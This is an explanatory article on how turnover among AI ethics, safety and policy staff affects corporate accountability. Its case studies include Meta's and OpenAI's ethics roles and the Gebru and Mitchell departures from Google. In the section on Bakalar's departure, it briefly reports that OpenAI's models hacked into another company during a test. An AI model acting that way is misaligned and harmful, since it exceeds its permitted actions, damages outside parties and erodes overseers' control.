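# AI ethics, safety and policy staff who move between technology companies, and what it means for accountability

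## Ethics, safety and policy jobs in AI companies, and how people move between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies employ people to assess how the technology affects users and the public, test it for dangerous abilities, and deal with governments over regulation. Few of these jobs existed before about 2018, and many people who have held them have since moved to competitors or outside research organizations, or left the field. Their work is often tied to a safety commitment, which is a company's promise about how it will develop, test or release AI. When they leave, the company may keep the commitment, change it or let it lapse, and outsiders may struggle to find out who is now responsible for it.

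The jobs fall into three groups. Ethics leads assess how a company's AI affects people and use their findings to advise on products or change them. They usually belong to a responsible AI team, which works on fairness, transparency and similar aims. Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour, build safeguards, and research how to keep models under control. Policy staff set the company's positions on AI rules and present them to governments and the public.

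### What the jobs give people the power to do

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, read 79 advertisements for responsible AI jobs from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Nearly half of the advertisements were for researchers. Of these, 24 sought technical researchers to study topics such as fairness, explainability and safety, and 14 sought people from law, philosophy or the social sciences to assess the impact of AI systems and to translate between product, legal and policy teams. Only four advertisements were for directors. Employers wanted those directors to put ethical principles into practice, draw up a company-wide plan and build the company's own expertise, but did not list stopping a product among their duties. The sample is small and comes from North America and Europe, so it is a rough guide at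 best.

Most ethics work is advisory. Kathy Baxter, who founded the ethical AI team at the software company Salesforce, told VentureBeat in 2021 that its members ask product teams where the training data will come from, what biases it may carry, and whether the product should exist. Sony had gone further by requiring its business units to submit information about the AI products they were building. An ethics office assessed each product, starting before anyone had written code.

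Safety staff can also influence a model's release by testing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a safety framework, a company's written rules linking a model's measured abilities to the safeguards it must have. Under these rules, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The employees who run the evaluation do not decide on the release, but their result changes what the company may do under its own rules. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) describes other safety teams that work after release, writing the usage policies, monitoring how people use the models and acting against violations.

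Decisions to block a release rest with more senior people. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, assesses each model that falls under the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI explicitly says cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse it. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 2026) requires an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. That is closer to a veto than anything OpenAI's advisers have, although the procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the two.

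Policy staff represent the company to regulators and lawmakers. The policy analysts whom Rismani and Moon describe interpret laws, apply them inside the organisation and give regulators feedback on existing rules. They have no formal role in product releases, but they influence what the company tells lawmakers it will accept. Their work overlaps with that of ethics staff. Salesforce's ethics office, for example, also discussed regulation with members of government.

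How much a team can achieve depends partly on its place in the company. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told VentureBeat that choosing between independence and integration was one of the basic tensions of the work. A team close to the product can catch problems before launch, while a separate one is freer to criticise in public. Timnit Gebru, the other former co-lead, warned that a company can point to a separate team as proof that it cares and then do nothing with the team's work. Organisational scholars call such a gap between stated policy and practice "decoupling", and interview studies of ethics staff have found evidence of it.

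### From ethics offices to safety officers

Salesforce opened its Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018, and by 2021 had moved it from the department for equality into the product organisation. By then Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Sony also had in-house ethics groups. These teams dealt mostly with harms that were already happening, such as facial recognition that misidentified Black people or algorithms that offered women less credit.

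The case for having them inside the company rested on access. In December 2020 Brookings' *If not AI ethicists like Timnit Gebru, who will hold Big Tech accountable?* put the argument in its strongest form: because companies build these systems on private data, their own ethicists are a key check on them and sometimes the only one. An academic can watch what YouTube recommends, but cannot change the algorithm to see what would happen otherwise. The occasion for the commentary was Gebru's departure from Google, which also showed how easily a company could lose that check. (Google and Facebook are both donors to Brookings.)

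From 2023, AI companies created a second group of jobs to deal with more extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons or models that escape human control. Anthropic issued the first version of its scaling policy that September. In December OpenAI published a trial version of its own framework, under which a preparedness team would run evaluations, forecast risks and send its reports to a new advisory group. By May 2024, when its board formed a safety and security committee, OpenAI had separate heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. That September, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee became an independent body of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and management would report to it on safety evaluations for major releases.

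By July 2026 Anthropic's policy was in its ninth version. The Responsible Scaling Officer now had a written list of duties, including reviewing major contracts, checking that the work had enough resources and receiving reports of violations.

### Routes out of a job

A rival may recruit someone who was not looking to leave. An employee may resign, with or without another job lined up or a stated reason. The company may dismiss the person, or close the whole team and either lay off its members or spread them across other departments. Another route became familiar in 2024, when Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, a smaller AI company, while Inflection continued to exist.

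These routes differ in who is left to keep a company's promise. After a resignation or dismissal, the post still exists and the company can fill it. Closing a team removes the post. After a mass hiring by another company, the company that made the promise continues without most of the people who would have kept it, and their new employer never made that promise.

The route someone took is not always clear. Jeff Dean, the Google executive responsible for AI research, said that Gebru had resigned; Gebru and others disputed this, and Brookings called it a dismissal. Many more people leave without any public explanation, and commentators then guess at the reason. A resignation letter or company announcement is evidence of what somebody said about a departure, while a guess based on the timing is weaker evidence, even when many people share it.

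### Who answers to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a superior or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of the word, which often means little more than good behaviour, and it can be checked against facts.

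Bovens's idea of consequences extends beyond fines and prosecutions to bad publicity, the loss of a career, and a veto, where the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. Someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act. Consequences don't have to follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

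Companies offer several things as accountability that fall short of it. Publishing a document provides transparency, which a forum needs, but it does not create a forum. Consulting the public before a decision is participation. Bovens also distinguishes accountability, which looks back at conduct, from control, which includes orders and incentives given in advance. Much of ethics leads' work, such as screening a product at the planning stage, is control in this sense.

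Bovens was writing about the European Union, and his scheme fits private companies awkwardly in places, since no parliament appoints a chief executive. Still, it sorts the arrangements at AI companies fairly well. OpenAI's advisory group can question and judge, but only the chief executive or the board can impose consequences. Anthropic promises regular risk reports that explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, points out that such a report lets Anthropic signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even as it decides to proceed. That explanation would be frank, but it becomes accountability only if some reader can act on it. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects some of the directors, can do so in one situation. Both must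 approve the report when the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that the company adds little to risks that rivals already create.

It can be just as hard to settle who the actor is. So many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that an outsider can rarely tell who did what, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. The forum can hold the organisation responsible as a single body, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Courts and regulators often prefer to hold the organisation responsible because they then don't have to work out which official did what. Judging individuals is fairer, but it takes detailed knowledge of who had which powers. For example, an ethics lead who could only advise against a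 release bears little of the blame for it compared with an executive who overruled the advice.

Staff turnover makes this worse. Bovens observed that committee members often leave before their rules take effect, or before anyone can see that the rules worked badly, so that an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". The company can still answer for its promise, but its former employee usually has no further duty to explain anything. Doctors who change hospitals remain subject to the same disciplinary tribunal, whereas AI ethicists and safety researchers have no professional body that could hold them to account as they move between employers.

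### Exit and voice

In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). In a later essay reflecting on the book, Hirschman explained that the comparison had favoured exit because leaving seemed to have no drawbacks except where people felt loyalty, while objecting takes time, effort and perhaps money.

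If leaving is that easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go early, and the organisation loses the members most likely to press for improvement. In a passage that Washington Monthly reprints, Hirschman suggests that the managers of a "lazy monopoly" may want to give uncomfortable critics a limited way out. The example there is a bad school district, where the parents who would have fought for reform move their children to private schools instead. The same could happen at an AI company. A safety researcher who can get a similar job at a competitor has less reason to spend a year arguing with management, and managers who are tired of the arguments have less reason to prevent the move.

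Hirschman gave a good reply to this in the same book. He argued that voice carries more weight when the listener believes the speaker might leave, though the employer also has to mind losing them. Brookings made a similar case about engineers and data scientists, whom it described as hard to replace and essential to the business. It thought the large technology companies plainly feared a revolt among them, but it also noted that Facebook and Uber, two of the most criticised, had no trouble hiring. An ethics lead is in a weaker position than an engineer, because a company can usually ship a product without an ethics lead. The company stands to lose credibility, which Gebru's presence had given Google. Once the person leaves, the threat is gone, and any influence has to come from outside, through the press, a regulator or a rival's example.

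Hirschman later thought he had underrated voice (speaking up) when he first compared it with exit (leaving), partly because people can benefit from taking part in an argument as well as find it a burden. For AI staff, the balance between the two also depends on pay, what their contracts let them say, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

### Whether a promise outlasts the people behind it

Continuity means that a commitment keeps its content, its resources and a person responsible for it after the people behind it leave. Three checks give a reasonable idea of whether this has happened.

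The first is whether the promise is written down, and in which version. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, of February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from recommendations for the whole industry that it said it could not commit to following unilaterally. Both texts are public and the company logs its changes, so readers can see that Anthropic kept the policy but dropped an important part of its content.

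The second check is a named successor. Anthropic commits to keeping the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whoever holds it. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve for one year and can be reappointed so that knowledge carries over. Both rules help, but a company can keep a post on its organisation chart and leave it empty, or fill it with someone who lacks the previous holder's staff or authority.

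Finally, at both Anthropic and OpenAI, much of what an outsider can verify about whether the company is keeping its promise depends on the company's own judgement. About once a year, Anthropic is to commission a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe. It must get outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automating AI research and important information has been redacted from the public version. According to Anthropic's log of changes, since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's abilities only where it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

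Seven cases from 2014 to 2026 show how such promises fared in practice. The same five questions apply to each:

1. What did the company hire the person to do, and what could they block?
2. Why and how did they move, as far as anyone has documented it?
3. Which promises were in force at the time?
4. What became of those promises?
5. Who answered for the result, to whom, and with what consequence?

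The second and fourth questions need separate evidence. If a company drops a promise a month after the promise's main defender leaves, the dates alone aren't enough to tell how the two events are connected. The company may have made the decision long before, or the person may have left because it was coming.

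## Meta's chief ethicist at OpenAI

Chloé Bakalar, a political philosopher, led AI ethics for about six years at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. She joined OpenAI as AI ethics lead in August 2025 and left in July 2026. Neither she nor the company has said why, and a month later nobody had taken her place. Asked about her exit, OpenAI said that ethics there has no single owner. That raises the question of whether each company in this field needs one person to answer for ethics or can share the job among many teams.

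### From Princeton to Facebook

Bakalar earned her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania and then held a research post at Princeton University, where she worked on information technology, ethics and democratic citizenship. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, she co-founded the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, an academic programme on the design and use of AI. Its members dealt directly with technology companies. In 2018 she became an assistant professor of political science at Temple University in Philadelphia.

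Facebook, as Meta was then called, approached her soon afterwards about a new job as an AI ethicist. She described the decision at a public discussion at Swarthmore College in April 2026, which the student newspaper, The Swarthmore Phoenix, covered in *‘AI and the Future of Humanity’* (2026). She said she had been very sceptical and took the job tentatively, because it offered a chance to fix problems she saw, or to help the company do better, at a very large scale. According to a biography from Health Evolution, a network of health-care executives, she joined Facebook's Responsible AI team in May 2019.

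She kept her post at Temple until 2024, so for most of her time at Meta she had another career to fall back on. By Hirschman's reasoning, that should have given any objections she raised more weight, though there is no public record of any.

### What she did at Meta

According to her official biographies, her job at Meta was to identify the ethical questions that the company's AI products raised, help staff understand them, and design tools and procedures for deciding them. None of the biographies mentions a power to stop a product.

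Bakalar did this work from inside an engineering team. At Swarthmore she said that she had wanted to get away from the usual model, which left ethics to researchers or compliance officers, and sit with the people building the systems and making the decisions. Her incentives, she said, were then "aligned exactly the same" as theirs. The drawback is that an ethicist who shares engineers' incentives also shares their reasons to ship the product.

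The most detailed public account of the method is *Fairness On The Ground*, a paper by Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021). Its 16 authors, all at Facebook, included Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later held a senior safety post at OpenAI. *Fairness On The Ground* separates two questions about fairness. The first is a question of values, about how a system should trade off the interests of different groups. The second is a question of fact, about whether the software and the people who label its data make the trade-off that the company chose. The paper offers a way to measure the second for each group.

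The division matters because nobody can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. Facebook noted in its own summary of the research that experts had identified dozens of definitions, many of them mathematically incompatible. Suppose a system screens 1,000 posts from each of two groups for abuse, and 500 posts from the first group and 100 from the second are abusive. In both groups it catches 80% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, so its error rates are equal. But 400 of the 450 flagged posts in the first group are abusive (89%), compared with 80 of 170 in the second (47%), so a flagged post from the second group is far more likely to be harmless. Testing can reveal this difference, but someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Engineers can then check whether the system meets that standard.

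Critics doubted how much such tools could do, including Fairness Flow, which Facebook offered to all its product teams. An expert told VentureBeat that Fairness Flow only reacted to the "ground truth" observable in the world, so it would miss problems in the company's industry itself. The same article cited a Carnegie Mellon University study that found evidence of discrimination on Facebook's advertising platform, although the company's written policies banned it.

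When chatbots arrived, Bakalar's responsibilities grew to include them. In December 2023, she told a health-care conference that language models were "still prediction machines" and nowhere near having feelings (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI’s Only Ethicist Reportedly Left Last Month. She Wasn’t Replaced*).

### Meta breaks up its responsible AI team

By then Meta had closed two ethics groups in 14 months. The first was Responsible Innovation, a team of about two dozen engineers and ethics experts. When Meta disbanded it in September 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that most members would move to other jobs at the company, but that some were not guaranteed one. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims.

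Meta broke up Bakalar's own team in November 2023, a spokesperson confirmed, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Most of the staff moved to Meta's nine-month-old generative AI product division, and others to AI infrastructure. The spokesperson said the staff would continue to support "responsible AI development and use". Meta was laying off employees and merging teams across the company that year, which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called a "year of efficiency".

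The stated reason was to bring these employees closer to product development. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* conceded that this made some sense, because staff inside a product team can raise potential harms during development. But it also cited reports that the team had been weak for some time, with little autonomy, and that an earlier restructuring in 2023 had left it a "shell of a team". Michael Bennett, who was responsible AI lead at Northeastern University, speculated to TechTarget from outside the company that Meta might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue or been deliberately spreading its members around.

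Meta's case for the break-up closely resembles Bakalar's case for working among engineers. But she worked among them as part of an ethics team. A specialist who moves alone into a product group reports to a manager whose first concern is the product, and has fewer colleagues to ask for a second opinion.

The break-up did not clearly violate any promise. In October 2023 Meta (2023) had set out its safety practices for the UK's AI Safety Summit. It described tests of whether its models could help someone make weapons, and pointed to voluntary commitments it had made to the White House that July. These promises were about testing models and sharing information, which Meta could do without a responsible AI team. After November, Meta's only assurance about the team's wider work on fairness was the spokesperson's general statement, which outsiders could not check.

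Bakalar stayed for another 21 months. Two weeks after the news broke, Forbes still called her chief ethicist of "Responsible AI" at Meta. According to her Princeton biographies, she continued to work across the company, but they don't give her position in the organisation or the size of her team. It isn't public who, if anyone, took over her programme in 2025. EPIC, an American privacy group, has criticised Meta for shifting its risk assessments from people to AI, which would be a large change in how the company reviews products, regardless of who leads its ethics work.

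### The chatbot rules

Some evidence of how ethics review worked at Meta emerged in August 2025, the month Bakalar joined OpenAI. Reuters had obtained a document of more than 200 pages that told Meta's staff and contractors what its chatbots were allowed to do. Global News covered the findings in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The rules permitted chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to write passages demeaning people because of their race. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, "including its chief ethicist".

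Bakalar held the title of chief ethicist at Meta, but Reuters did not name the ethicist or say when the approval happened. There is no public evidence of whether the worst passages were in the text at the time, how much of it the ethicist had read, or whether anyone objected. On this evidence, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for those passages.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the parts about flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those parts erroneous and out of line with company policy, and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not yet revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. The company declined to share the new version.

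Two senators then demanded answers from Meta. Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Zuckerberg to preserve all relevant records and produce documents for Congress. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey mentioned the chief ethicist's reported approval of the rules and complained that Meta had changed them only after the press obtained them. Neither senator pursued the individuals who had approved the rules. In Bovens's terms, they treated Meta as a single body, so none of those individuals had to explain their own decision in public.

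The episode is awkward for both sides of the argument about ethics leads, because Meta had both a chief ethicist and several departments sharing the review, and the passages were still approved. Perhaps each group assumed that another had checked the section on children. This often happens when many people sign a long document, but nobody has confirmed that it happened here.

### Less than a year at OpenAI

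Bakalar joined OpenAI's technical staff. The next month, she laid out her approach in a Princeton University talk, *Doing Good Well*. According to the announcement, ethical principles must appear not only in "manifestos and memos" but also in product roadmaps, metrics and "incident playbooks", the plans a company follows when something goes wrong. She planned to discuss how to make and document decisions under uncertainty, for example when openness makes misuse easier.

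Most of what is known about the job comes from the Financial Times. One anonymous source familiar with her role told the newspaper that she worked mainly on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. According to *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, the same source said that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that there was no replacement. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed these claims.

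In her public remarks in these months, she argued both against holding AI back and for developing it more slowly. In a video for IE Insights' *Who Decides AI's Values?*, she said the biggest risk was opportunity cost. She feared that people preoccupied with the end of humanity would hold AI back, much as they had held back nuclear energy, and that others would lose the benefits. At Swarthmore, she said that "we do better when we go a little bit more slowly", since this leaves time to check for dangers. She thought "serious collective-action problems" made this difficult, because each company believes that if it slows down, a worse rival will get there first. She also doubted that regulators could do much about this, since they act slowly, their fines are small for companies of this size, and Congress had been unwilling to pass a law on AI.

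OpenAI did not announce Bakalar's departure. The Financial Times reported it in August 2026, and she declined to comment. The Free Press Journal noted that her LinkedIn profile still listed the OpenAI job. No later job of hers has become public.

### Guesses about why she left

Bakalar left during a summer in which OpenAI also lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. The company had admitted that its models hacked into another company during a test, and it had slowed work on its next model, Astra, to tighten security. The Financial Times reported all this in its article on Bakalar's departure but did not say that any of it was the reason. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* listed her among a wave of departures as the company rebuilt its leadership before an expected stock-market listing. Its sources discussed strategy and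 the executives as a group, but none explained why she left.

An essay for the Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, gives a much fuller account. 波波夫 (2026), in *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (roughly, "Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists, again"), attributes both of her moves to commercial pressure. In this account, the break-up of the responsible AI team turned ethics review at Meta into a rubber stamp, so Bakalar went to OpenAI to get closer to the most advanced models. It says she lacked support and influence there and returned to academic life after about a year.

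All of this is inference, and parts of it are weakly supported. Bakalar stayed at Meta for nearly two years after the break-up, which weakens the case that it caused her to leave. The essay gives no source for the return to academia. It also claims that OpenAI announced it would no longer have a single chief ethics officer, but the company's published statement said only that ethics had no single owner there. Long passages describe checklists that Bakalar supposedly built at Meta, with detailed steps for handling problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but the essayist admits that Meta never published any such list and that these are illustrative reconstructions.

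The essay is more useful for the five tensions it finds in jobs like hers:

- Companies want to release products quickly, while ethical review takes time.
- An ethics chief has a prestigious title but little real power.
- When every team shares responsibility, dedicated oversight dissolves.
- Philosophical values become distorted when engineers turn them into rules and measurements.
- Academics are used to independence and open debate, and companies keep their work secret.

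Bakalar's record supports some of these better than others. She described the pressure for speed herself, and no public account of either job mentions a veto. Her fairness research partly answers the fourth by separating the choice of values from the measurement, although somebody still has to make that choice. The tension over secrecy is harder to judge because outsiders have seen almost nothing of her internal advice at either company, although she published research while at Facebook and spoke in public while at OpenAI.

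In Hirschman's terms, her departure was exit without public voice. An employee may have good reasons for leaving quietly, including wanting a different job, so her departure alone does not give outsiders evidence of a dispute.

### One ethicist or many teams

When the Financial Times asked about her departure, an OpenAI spokesperson thanked her and said, "AI ethics doesn't live with one owner or team at OpenAI." The spokesperson added that ethical considerations were "deeply embedded" in the model building done by several research teams. A month earlier, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had similarly said he wanted safety work integrated with the development of new models so that it could influence decisions sooner.

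Bakalar had said something that sounds almost the same. She told a conference that ethics is "everyone's responsibility", that colleagues shouldn't just come to people like her, and that there should never be only "one person who serves as the moral centre of an AI developer". But she introduced the point as someone "whose job it is to lead this work", so she was asking colleagues to share work that somebody still led. With her post empty, OpenAI was defending shared responsibility without, as far as outsiders can tell, anyone leading the work.

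There are good arguments against relying on one ethicist. Colleagues can hand over a difficult question and stop thinking about it, one person cannot read everything a company of this size produces, and the company has no ethicist if that person resigns. One person also has one set of values, and Bakalar wanted models that could handle several. She told IE Insights that regulators, users, outside experts and the people building the technology should all have a say, and she suggested hearing from them through regular polls and deliberative forums.

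Sharing the work succeeds when the problem routinely comes up for a team and the team can measure it. In the fairness research at Facebook, for example, policy staff can choose a trade-off, engineers can test for it, and it is clear who should handle a bad result. Hospitals treat hygiene in much the same way. Everyone has to wash their hands, but an infection-control lead still counts the infections and asks ward staff to explain a rise.

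Spreading responsibility for ethics across teams works less well when a problem falls between teams, or when every team has a reason to ignore it. Machine consciousness probably falls between teams. No product depends on the answer, so no team would naturally take it up after the person working on it left. Advertising may be a problem that every team has a reason to ignore. Zoë Hitzig, who worked on ethics and policy questions at OpenAI, resigned earlier in 2026 over the company's plan to try advertisements in ChatGPT, according to City AM's *Should we be worried that AI’s referees are leaving the pitch?*. Her job supports OpenAI's claim that other people there were thinking about ethics. But she evidently could not stop the trial, which shows how little their work may count when a decision brings in money.

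The word "ethics" makes OpenAI's claim harder to check. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) start from the observation that different groups mean different things by AI ethics in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a case study of how OpenAI has used the terms "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" in public. A team that tests whether a model will help to make a weapon might fairly say that it does ethical work, even if nobody is asking whether the company should encourage lonely people to confide in a chatbot.

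By Bakalar's own standard, if ethics is part of how OpenAI builds models, the company should have metrics, records of decisions, and a plan that names who acts when something goes wrong. OpenAI has some of this for dangerous model abilities, where its Preparedness Framework sets out who makes recommendations and who decides. The framework does not require an ethics lead, so leaving the post empty did not violate it. The company's statement named no team, document or responsible person for the subjects Bakalar reportedly worked on.

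Someone accountable for ethics at a company needs to know who made each moral judgement and on what grounds, and to be able to explain it to a board or a regulator. They don't have to make every judgement themselves. This is a smaller job than being the company's moral centre, and the company can fill it again when somebody leaves. When Pearl asked OpenAI to confirm that it now had no ethicist, a representative sent back the statement the company had already given to the Financial Times.

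## Ethics teams at Google and Twitter, 2020 to 2022

Two earlier ethics teams, at Google and Twitter (now X), published research on their employers' technology, whereas Bakalar's advice stayed inside the companies. Outsiders can therefore follow what happened to the teams' work after the people left. Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders between December 2020 and February 2021, and Twitter closed its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022.

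### From Microsoft to Google

Both leaders of the Google team came from Microsoft. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) traces their moves. Margaret Mitchell was building an app that describes scenes aloud to blind people when she noticed that her software labeled a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". It also captioned a fire at an oil depot "great view". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such problems full-time and formed a small ethics research team in late 2017.

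Timnit Gebru joined a Microsoft research group that summer, after a doctorate at Stanford. In February 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products, including one from Microsoft, were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru had given her bosses little warning of the study. A product manager questioned her about it, and the lab then promoted the press coverage on its homepage. Brookings credited the research with prompting moratoriums on facial recognition.

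Mitchell then asked Gebru to join her at Google. Gebru hesitated because women who had worked there warned her about the culture and because Google had a contract to analyse military drone footage. She accepted when Mitchell offered to share the leadership, and started in September 2018.

The team mainly did research and had no power to stop a product, so it worked by persuasion. After a quiet chat with one of its members, engineers changed a Gmail feature that had suggested "he" in replies about engineers. The team also helped convince Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs far more widely. Engineers were often unavailable for this work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), peers envied the team for producing work that challenged mainstream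 practice.

Google's main promise at the time was a set of seven AI principles it had announced in 2018, including a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Google removed that pledge in February 2025, four years after Gebru and Mitchell left.

### The language-model paper

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Nobody had invited their team. Google was already using a language model in its search engine. That month Gebru began a paper on the risks with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* brought together earlier findings on the energy used in training and the difficulty of documenting bias in enormous data sets, and contained no new experiments.

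In November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru's manager read the objections aloud to her, because he had instructions not to send them. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made its review process more transparent. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. The same day she emailed a list for women at Google's AI lab, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents. Kacholia rejected the offer the next day, criticised the email, and ended Gebru's employment immediately.

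Gebru said that Google fired her, while Google has always maintained that she resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her email and the account that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, sent to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for an answer. He said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said that she had alerted the publicity and policy staff before she started writing, heard no objection in two months, and sent the draft to more than 30 researchers.

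The two sides agree on the main events. Gebru set conditions for staying and proposed to leave later if Google refused them. Google refused and chose an earlier date, so "resigned" is at best an incomplete description. Dean's criticism of the paper is also hard to reconcile with the outcome, because authors normally fix missing citations by revising, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Dean said that he and Kacholia had made the final decision, but Simonite could not establish who had first wanted the paper stopped, or why.

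In Hirschman's terms, Gebru had backed voice with the threat of exit. This failed because the executives who received her offer were willing to lose her.

### Mitchell's dismissal and its aftermath

After Gebru's exit, Mitchell used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she thought were discriminatory. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. Kahn (2021), in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*, reported the company's explanation that she had taken confential business documents and other employees' private data off its network. Mitchell said she had been looking for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, and her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Her union feared retaliation. Nobody seems to dispute that she ran the search, but it is unclear whether Google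 would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

Google kept the Ethical AI team. A day before Mitchell's dismissal, it put the team and several other fairness groups under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Kacholia would no longer oversee them. But the team had less freedom, as research on sensitive or commercial subjects would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher elsewhere at Google, complained that lawyers had already toned down another language-model paper and cut its references to Google's technology.

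Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, questioning the company's commitment to preventing harm from AI. The organisers of the field's main fairness conference removed Google as a sponsor, and Dean later admitted to a "reputational hit". By Bovens's definition, this was a weak form of accountability. Dean explained himself and the company lost some standing, but none of those asking questions could make Google publish the review or change its rules.

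Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in late 2021. Desmond reports in *Update on AI Ethics* that foundations gave it $3.7 million and that two more Google employees followed her there. Mitchell became chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for anyone to download. The two disagreed about whether others should try to do ethics work inside large companies. Gebru told VentureBeat that such work was impossible without strong labour and whistleblower protection. In interviews, ethics staff elsewhere have also reported that raising concerns carries personal risk. Mitchell still thought the work could be done, because she saw profit as one more value to weigh.

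### What a model card contains

One piece of the team's work has long outlasted its leaders' employment. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every AI model they release. Gebru was one of the nine authors, and the idea extended her work at Microsoft on data sheets for data sets. She had based those on the standard sheets that describe electronic components, which she had used at Apple.

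A full card has nine parts:

| Part | What the developer writes there |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence |
| Intended use | The planned uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or conditions that may change the results |
| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing |
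| Training data | The same for training, as far as the developer can disclose it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group, and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Moral questions the model raises |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining warnings and advice |

The most original part of the proposal is reporting results for separate groups. If a developer tests a face-recognition model on 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show darker-skinned women, and it gets 30 of those and 18 of the other 900 wrong, its overall accuracy is still 95.2%. A card that follows the proposal would also show that the error rate is 30% for darker-skinned women and 2% for everyone else. Checking women and darker-skinned people separately might still hide the problem, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for combinations of groups.

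A card has no force of its own. The company writes it, chooses the tests, and may leave out anything it considers secret.

### How the practice spread

Mitchell picked the name "model cards" because it sounded neutral, and promoted the idea within Google as a kind of product. The cloud division used the cards to show customers how well its face detection worked on different kinds of images.

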